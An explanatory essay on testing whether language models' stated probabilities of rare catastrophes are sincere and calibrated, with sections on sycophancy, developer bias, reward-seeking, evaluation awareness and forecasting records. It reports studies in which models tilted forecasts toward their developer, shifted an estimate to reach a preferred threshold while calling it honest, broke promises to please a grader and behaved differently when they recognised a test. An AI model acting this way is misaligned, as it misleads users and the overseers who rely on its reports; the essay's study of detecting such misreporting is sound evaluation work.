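A model may give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% for the same event when asked in different ways. One of these may be the estimate that guides its decisions, or the model may have no stable estimate and produce a new one for each wording.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single estimate can explain a model's answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. For each case, they asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case produces all 16 answers.

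For the most capable models, a hidden number inferred from the probability judgments predicted the decisions well, and one inferred from the decisions predicted the probability judgments well. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability reflects something its decisions also depend on.

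However, the hidden number takes its scale from the stated probability. If a model always stated half its estimate, the hidden number would also be half as large and would predict just as well. The understatement would show only in the threshold at which the model acts. If told to act above 10%, it would act whenever its stated probability passed 5%. The lowest threshold in the study was 5%, so the study didn't test how models act on a stated probability of 0.1%.

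An estimate can also change from run to run. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. An evaluator can therefore save a piece of reasoning that doesn't state a probability, continue it in two separate copies of the conversation, and ask for a probability in one and a decision in the other. This reduces the noise and prevents the model from adjusting one answer to match the other.

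### Compare the stated probability with choices

Suppose a model advises a company that would lose $10 million in a flood. The model puts the chance of a flood this year at 0.1%, so the expected loss is $10,000. But it recommends buying insurance at any price up to $200,000, which would be the break-even price if the chance were 2%.

The model may have understated its estimate, but aversion to large losses could also explain the choice. If the flood would bankrupt the company, the model might treat the loss as 20 times as bad as its dollar amount, and 0.1% × 20 × $10 million is also $200,000. The price lets us infer only the product of the probability and the weight on the loss.

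To separate the two, the evaluator can ask about the same loss when its probability is known, for example when it depends on drawing the one losing ticket out of 1,000.

| Question | Estimate of 2%, no aversion | Estimate of 0.1%, loss counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price for flood insurance | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Highest price if the chance is known to be 0.1% | $10,000 | $200,000 |
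| Known chance at which it would pay $200,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

The last row gives the implied estimate even if both explanations are partly true. If the model would pay $200,000 when the chance is known to be 0.5%, its choices imply an estimate of 0.5%, five times what it stated.

This comparison can still wrongly suggest that a stated probability is insincere. A model may pay extra to avoid a risk whose probability is uncertain, or recommend whatever cover is standard for such a company without using a probability. Insurance also makes little sense for a global catastrophe, since there may be nobody left to pay or receive the money. A more suitable question is how much to spend on a precaution that would halve the risk.

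Some mismatches come from mistakes in working out the best decision. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for these in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by giving GPT-5.5 the probability and asking only for the decision. With medium reasoning effort, it reliably chose the action the probability implied, but without reasoning it did so only 87% to 90% of the time.

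*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works whatever the model's attitude to losses, provided there are enough outcomes. Among patients to whom the model gives the same probability of a disease, those it diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the others. If they are ill more often, the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probability left out.

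Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four medical tasks. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The test has little power for rare events, because six events in a set of 300 questions are too few for a useful comparison.

Older models did much worse at betting. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open Metaculus questions and then let them bet at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet, but the strongest models showed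 almost no such effect.

### Change the audience, the stakes or the role

An evaluator can also keep the event the same and change who is asking (an anxious parent, an insurer or a regulator, for example), what depends on the answer, or the role the prompt gives the model. If the stated probability changes, at least one of the answers differs from the model's best estimate, unless the change in the prompt is itself evidence about the event. For example, a dam inspector who asks about one particular dam may have found a crack in it.

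*BASIL* (2025) separates deference to the user from a reasonable response to new information. It compares the probabilities a model gives when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. A difference between the last two suggests that the model is deferring to the user. The study measures changes in log-odds, a scale that also suits small probabilities.

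This test needs no outcomes, so the evaluator can make it as large as the budget allows. If σ is the standard deviation of the log-odds between runs and δ is the difference to detect, 80% power at the 5% level takes about

15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs of each version. With σ = 0.5, detecting a 1.5-fold difference in odds takes 24 runs per version, and a 1.1-fold difference takes about 430. The evaluator should also use several wordings, because one may have an effect of its own.

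What a model says can depend heavily on its audience. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of people's conduct with what the models told those people. When GPT-5 had independently judged a person to be in the wrong, it told the person otherwise 40.6% of the time. For Claude the figure was 27.7%, the lowest of the seven models. These are moral judgments, so the effect may differ in size for probabilities.

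### Questions in which the developer has an interest

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found such an effect on probabilities. Six models were asked for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. Claude Opus 4.7's average answer was 6.5 percentage points lower for Anthropic, its developer, than for other companies. The difference was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias towards their developer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer was 1.2 points higher for Google.

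A second experiment makes it unlikely that the models had taken the question to be partly about the company. The user quoted a post that criticized language models and asked for the chance that any company would use them to reach artificial general intelligence by 2035. Tagging Anthropic in the post raised Opus 4.7's answer by about 3.2 points compared with tagging other companies.

A model can pass one test of this kind and fail another. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek treated their own developers' controversies more favourably than others (p < 10⁻⁵), while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect. However, the two OpenAI models that Betley and colleagues tested showed no such bias in their forecasts.

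An evaluator could ask AIRO's OpenAI and Anthropic models, and models from other companies, to estimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by OpenAI's systems and the risk of one caused by Anthropic's. Suppose an OpenAI model gives 0.1% for OpenAI's systems and 0.3% for Anthropic's. If models from other companies give the same two numbers, OpenAI's systems may be safer. If they give 0.2% for both, the OpenAI model's estimates favour its developer by a factor of three relative to the others.

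Models generally acknowledge that AI is dangerous. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question varied far more, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

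This agreement is not evidence of sincerity. The question came word for word from a published survey, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments. The question was also about AI in general, so the answers can't show whether a model favours its own developer.

### Check the reasoning, repeated answers and internal activity

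If a model reaches 2% in its written reasoning but answers 0.1%, the evaluator should find out why. The model may have corrected a mistake or rounded badly. But reasoning that supports the answer can also be misleading.

In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the "good" side about 90% of the time, rather than the expected 50%. In one run, Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate in steps from 54 million to 36 million, just far enough to pass the 40 million threshold, while still describing the answer as honest in its summarized reasoning. The revisions were therefore better evidence of whether the estimate was sincere than the model's description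 of its motives.

Token probabilities and repeated samples are weaker tests of sincerity. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that on unfamiliar questions, older GPT models' token probabilities showed low confidence in their answers, while their stated confidence remained too high. This gap doesn't show which measure guides the model's decisions. Repeating the question mainly tests stability, and a model can copy a number from a survey and give it every time.

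Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small statistical model that uses that activity to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe's estimate of a risk is higher than the probability the model stated, the model may be withholding information. However, Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes learn from labelled examples, which add outside information, so their output is not simply the model's own estimate. Rare events also provide few examples to train on. An evaluator could instead train the probe on problems whose probabilities can be calculated, but would then have to show that it also works on real events.

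### How training can tilt a report

A proper score rewards a sincere report only if nothing else affects the reward. Suppose the people or models that rate answers also slightly prefer reassuring ones, so a report of p loses an extra c × p. If the model's estimate is q, the Brier score then favours the report

p = q − c/2

With c = 0.02, the best report is one percentage point too low, or zero if the estimate is below 1%. A preference of the same size for cautious answers would make it one point too high. With the logarithmic score, the best report satisfies q − p = c × p(1 − p), so it understates a small probability by only about 2% of its value.

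| Estimate | Brier, reassuring answers preferred | Brier, cautious answers preferred | Logarithmic, reassuring answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 51% | 49.5% |
| 1% | 0% | 2% | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.098% |

A preference too weak to notice on ordinary questions can therefore reduce a small probability to zero or multiply it by eleven. In OptimismBench, chat training had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama, which suggests that different developers' methods can also shift stated probabilities in different directions.

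Training can also affect a model's stated probabilities and its decisions differently. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models for stating probabilities close to the true ones, measured by squared error, the stated probabilities improved but the decisions did not necessarily improve. Rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions without a corresponding improvement in the stated probabilities.

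A model may also be reward-seeking, meaning that it acts on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task.

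For a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is strong evidence that the model became more sensitive to the grader during training, although it comes only from promises and from unreleased versions of one model.

The same design could test forecasts. One copy of the model would read documents stating that graders reward high probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and the other would read that graders reward low ones. The documents should not discuss the risk itself, since that could give the model good reason to change its estimate.

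### Models that recognise a test

A model may answer sincerely only when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models, when asked, told tests from real use with accuracy well above chance. A forecasting question with a fixed answer format is easy to recognise, and AIRO's models can find the dashboard online.

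Betley and colleagues measured the effect by adding a sentence to the giraffe prompt and similar ones, telling the model it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell almost to zero for Opus 4.7 and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who announces a test may therefore get less biased answers than ordinary users.

The evidence is mixed, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as before. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of testing can miss cases, especially in summaries. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 mentioned a test in 5.1% of its full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

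The evaluator can ask for the same probability with a notice, without one, and as part of a realistic task such as drafting an emergency budget. The realistic task also changes the stakes, so a different probability in that case may have a cause other than insincerity.

### What a null result is worth

| Test that finds no difference | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
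| Audience, stakes and role | These changes have no effect larger than the test could detect | The same tilt in every version |
| Choices against stated probability | The stated number is a good guide to these decisions | A tilt in both the number and the choices |
| Own developer against others | The model doesn't favour its developer on this question | Understatement of the risk from all AI systems |
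| Repeated samples and token probabilities | The answer is stable and the methods agree | A stable number that the model doesn't act on |
| Written reasoning | The text shows no sign of a tilt | An influence that the text leaves out |
| Internal activity | This probe found no conflicting estimate | Information that the probe missed |
| Beliefs about the grader | Learning these preferences did not change the forecast | Documents that failed to change what the model had learned |
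| Notice of an evaluation | The notice makes no detectable difference | A model that recognised the test without it |

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its estimates and still pass their test. If the test finds no misreporting, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would have detected it. To estimate this, the evaluator can train copies of an open model to state a tenth of their usual probability for AI risks, then run the test on both the altered and unaltered copies.

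If the test catches 80% of the altered copies and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a null result multiplies the odds of such a tilt by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. An evaluator who began with a 20% probability of a tilt would then lower it to about 5%. If the test catches only 20% of the altered copies, the probability falls only to 18%. Both results may be too low, because a tilt that the evaluator trained into a model could be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

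## Judge how far the results extend to events without precedent

A model might have an observed-to-expected ratio close to 1 across thousands of questions about coups, epidemics and banking crises, and show no sign of insincerity. Suppose it gives an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.47%, AIRO's figure at launch. Trusting that number means assuming that a model calibrated on questions with outcomes is also calibrated on a question that may never have one. For that to be true, four things that hold for the resolved questions must also hold for this one.

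| What must carry over | How it could fail | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Coups have a long record and daily news, while an AI catastrophe has mostly arguments and published estimates | Whether the model stays calibrated on ordinary questions without news or base rates |
| Reasoning | The model adjusts a base rate for coups but repeats a survey result for AI | Whether its written reasoning takes the same steps in both cases |
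| Error | The model understates severe or distant events more than mild or near ones | Whether the observed-to-expected ratio changes with severity, horizon or domain |
| Reference class | The past cases behind the forecast differ from the event in ways that matter | How much the forecast changes under other defensible classes |

An evaluator should name the target questions, and say whether the test results will apply to them, before asking the model about them. Otherwise, the evaluator's reaction to a forecast can influence whether they think the track record applies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial forecasting systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement is campaigning for such a treaty, set the answers aside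 because the question seemed unlike those on which AI forecasters have shown skill. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the systems the first time they seriously challenged his views.

### How much uncertainty the extra step adds

Let θ be the ratio of true to stated risk on the tested questions, and θ* the same ratio for the target event. Then

ln θ* = ln θ + δ

where δ is the transfer error, the part of the model's error that the tested questions don't share with the target. Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that θ is within a factor a of its estimate, and 95% sure that the transfer error is within a factor b. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal on the log scale, the combined factor is

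exp √[(ln a)² + (ln b)²]

| Limit on the transfer error | Combined factor if the test fixes θ within a factor of 2 | Combined factor after a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 | 3 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 105 | 100 |

With a tenfold limit and a ratio of about 1 on the tested questions, a stated 0.47% is compatible with a risk from 0.04% to 5%. Even an unlimited number of questions about coups would barely narrow that range.

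The limit is a judgement, which the evaluator can inform by measuring how much θ varies between domains, severities and horizons within the test. This helps because extending the results to an event without precedent probably adds at least as much uncertainty as extending them from one kind of ordinary event to another. Treating domains as exchangeable in a pooled model requires a similar assumption, but the evaluator can test that one by leaving out a domain and checking the model's prediction for it.

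### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest study of human forecasts on these questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. A catastrophe means that over 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

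| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of a catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about six times for 2100. AIRO's launch figures of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are close to the 2022 experts' figures, though its models may have had access to the tournament's results.

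In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), months of debate hardly changed participants' minds. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which limits how much early outcomes can settle. If two groups give the same probability to every event before 2030, the outcomes of those events have a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't favour either group's forecast for 2100.

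By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates are all close to zero, and none is significant.

A strong link is therefore unlikely, but the data could hide a moderate one. Luck affects accuracy scores, and it shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

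observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, and a study of 100 forecasters would fail to detect it about half the time. The participants also differed little in skill, with a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

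Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about improbable events that did not happen.

For questions beyond 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say. According to Hadshar, participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 12% among all AI experts, though that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts among themselves, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other more than insight into the risk.

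### Repeated underestimates of AI progress

The resolved questions did reveal one clear error, which is that both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

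| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That figure would be right only if the outcomes were independent, but all four depend on how fast language models improved. If they effectively count as one outcome, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

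The experts' advantage did not extend to other technologies. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only about AI. A correction fitted to either field would have made forecasts in the other worse.

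Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly.

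Todd may have listed the forecasts that missed and left out accurate ones, but he partly addresses this concern by scoring his own formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the two that fell outside both involved much faster progress than he expected. Like most forecasters, he also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Catastrophe forecasts, too, are about effects on the world, so faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show that forecasts of harm are too low by the same factor.

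The tournament offers a rough estimate of how much the speed of progress matters. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 1% probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. Their unconditional forecast for AI-caused extinction was 0.225%, which implies that being sure of such AI by 2070 would raise the risk about fourfold. The experts' figures were 6% and 2%. The two groups' forecasts differ sixfold even when both assume the technology arrives by 2070, so most of their dispute is about what AI would do.

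AIRO's models give a smaller effect over a shorter period. Their factor of 1.42 for fast progress would raise the 2030 forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But that factor is an untested conditional forecast, and in simulated worlds, information about such changes improved models' forecasts only slightly.

### One event, several reference classes

The Millennium Prize Problems show how reference classes can give conflicting estimates and how much one surprise can prove. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving another that year.

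Past results give several ways to estimate that chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland notes that one problem has been solved in the 25 years since the prize began, which gives a fairly high rate, but that the problems are about a century old on average, which gives a lower one. He is unsure whether AI's results on mathematical benchmarks are also a relevant reference class. The table shows the probability each class gives that at least one of the six remaining problems is solved within a year. For the benchmark class, it uses the FrontierMath problems that AI could not solve at the end of 2025. By the following September, AI could solve about 90% of them.

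| Reference class | Record | Chance for at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| The seven problems since they were first posed | One solution in about 700 problem-years | 0.9% |
| The seven problems since 2000 | One solution in about 175 problem-years | 3.4% |
| FrontierMath problems that AI could not yet solve | About 90% solved in nine months | Nearly 100% |

The benchmark class gives a probability about 30 times that of the prize's own record and over 100 times that of the longer one. Each has an obvious weakness. The historical classes describe human mathematicians, and the benchmark contains problems with known answers, which may not require new ideas. (The September score was also not available in the summer, though the benchmark had already beaten expectations by then.)

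A forecaster who isn't sure which class applies can average over them. An answer of 5% then implies a weight of only 2% to 4% on the benchmark class, depending on which historical record gets the rest. The forecast depends almost entirely on that weight, which careful counting within each class doesn't determine. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe must also choose weights, for instance between past technologies that people learned to control and technologies that can kill on a large scale. Results on coups and banking crises don't test those weights, because the relevant classes for those events imply much more similar probabilities.

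### What the solved problems prove about the forecasters

On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the estimated cost at $10 million or more. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in the programming language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

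If the event happens, the likelihood ratio between a rival forecast of 50% and the 5% forecast is 0.5/0.05, or 10 in the rival's favour. An observer who had given the rival a 20% chance of being the better forecaster would raise that to about 71%.

That calculation is fair only if the observer picked the question in advance. People discuss this forecast because the event happened, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Suppose calibrated forecasters gave 5% to each of 20 independent events and the rival gave 50% to each. There would be a 64% chance that at least one event happened, and a critic could then pick out that event and report a ratio of 10 against the calibrated forecasters. If exactly one event happened, the full record would favour the 5% forecasts by about 20,000 to 1. The Millennium forecast is therefore most informative when it is scored together with the forecasts that people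 have forgotten.

Different resolution criteria could reverse the result. Mayland forecast a version of the question in which the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution, and its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. If the summer question had required recognition within the year, it would resolve No, and the ratio would be 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, in favour of the forecasters who said 5%. Forecasts with other conditions are not comparable either. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave that a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030.

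Even so, it is hard to dismiss the fact that these forecasts underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, and Todd himself gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. An evaluator has good reason to treat AI forecasts as a separate domain with its own error, and to expect their probabilities of rapid progress to be too low until newer forecasts show otherwise.

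### Validation on proxy tasks

If the target has no outcome, an evaluator can test the forecaster on a related quantity that has one. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) did this in *Scalable Delphi* with a version of the Delphi method. In the standard method, experts give estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with copies of a language model in different roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, with the aim of estimating quantities like the probability that a ransomware attack on a hospital succeeds.

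In the main test, a panel of five predicted how often an AI agent succeeds on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' mean success rate was used as the prediction. The panel's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates.

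The stated uncertainty was much less reliable. The plausible ranges that panelists gave for their answers contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion can also make the panel look more certain than it should. In one of the paper's comparisons, discussion cut the average difference between roles played by the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend disagreement between models and the spread before discussion as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

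When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation on two benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero, so the panels had relied on knowing the systems. Nobody can know an AI system in this way before it exists. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when an agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen.

The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, but they agreed less when conditions were less familiar. Both models' median estimate of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under high warming was about 65 mm, while the human experts' was 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

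These results are good support for filling in a risk model with ordinary quantities, but weak support for estimates of catastrophe. An average error of five percentage points hardly matters for a success rate of 40%, but it is 50 times the size of a 0.1% risk. Benchmark tasks also lack defenders who notice the attack and criminals who decide whether it is worth the trouble. Lorenz and Fritz say that none of their checks can give final proof.

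### Should these probabilities inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The case for this view is that a government can reasonably rely on a probability that comes from comparable past cases, a well-tested theory or a forecaster with a record on similar questions. An AI catastrophe has no comparable cases and no such theory, and forecasters' available records concern elections, wars and share prices.

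Better models may not help. Astral Codex Ten quotes a related argument by the same two authors that geopolitical events have a large "irreducible error" and that human forecasters are already close to the limit. So far, AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans, which fits that claim but would also fit a trend in which AI soon overtakes them.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) objects to the habit of exchanging such numbers, known as P(doom), for "probability of doom". He argues that they draw attention away from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and that even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. His example is a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether the demand would be for mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a government with a correct forecast of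 6% for an AI catastrophe would not know from it whether to guard laboratories, power grids or elections. Harford does see an advantage in AIRO's questions about smaller losses, because people can observe those losses and might learn from them about larger ones.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend using probability estimates alongside preparation for surprises. The best argument for such estimates is that a government's decisions imply a judgement about the risk even if it refuses to state a number. By the same reasoning as for banking crises, a precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the risk of losing L units is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds 2/L. Anyone who rejects the precaution when L is 10,000 is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%, and stating a probability at least lets others question that judgement.

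The critics can reply that a bad number is worse than an open admission of ignorance, because officials may give it the authority of a measurement. Whether that is so depends on the decision. With the range of 0.04% to 5% calculated above for AIRO's 2030 forecast, the answer is clear at both ends:

| Size of the loss, L | Buy the precaution if the risk exceeds | What a range of 0.04% to 5% implies |
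|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02% | Buy it |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | The range doesn't settle it |
| 20 | 10% | Don't buy it |

The 2022 tournament provides some evidence that people can disagree widely about a probability and still make the same decision. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an additional $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among existential risks. They differed on how to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on those risks, where superforecasters put nuclear risk first in the final survey. Comparing the probabilities of several dangers can also draw attention back to neglected ones, which answers part of Harford's complaint about attention. The superforecasters, for example, put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI.

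The critics are right to object to headline figures without a range, because the forecasters' records don't support a distinction between 4% and 6%. But such probabilities should still play some part in policy, because a wide range is enough for some decisions. Where it isn't, a government can still favour precautions that help against many different disasters.

### A form for reporting results

A calibration report should show how much its target events differ from the questions it tested. This form is filled in for an invented test with the same three domains as the pooling example.

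| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Model version, prompt, search tools, number of runs and rule for combining them |
| Target, named before the forecast | AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, stated probability 0.5% |
| Range of probabilities tested | 0.05% to 5%, on 1,340 questions, of which 200 were below 0.1% |
| Events | 11 happened and 6.7 were expected; below 0.1%, none happened and 0.1 were expected |
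| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.6, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.9 if outcomes are independent and about 0.4 to 4.2 with a design effect of 2.8 |
| Domains, observed against expected | Coups 2 against 0.5, banking crises 9 against 6, large epidemics 0 against 0.2 |
| Assumptions | The design effect, the source used to resolve each question, and a transfer error of at most tenfold, with reasons |
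| Not tested | Probabilities below 0.05%, horizons beyond 12 months, events caused by AI, deaths above the highest threshold, and any tilt that the sincerity tests would probably miss |

The row on events matters most for small probabilities. A reader who saw only the overall ratio might conclude that the model is roughly calibrated at 0.05%, but the expected number of events in that range was only 0.1, so the test could hardly have shown otherwise.

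The evaluator can then extend the result to the target in a separate step. Applying the wider interval for the ratio to the stated 0.5% gives a risk of about 0.2% to 2%. Adding a tenfold transfer error widens this to about 0.05% to 9%. The evaluator should report both ranges and state which part comes from outcomes and which from judgement. An evaluator who can't defend any limit on the transfer error should leave the second range blank and report only how the model did on the test questions.
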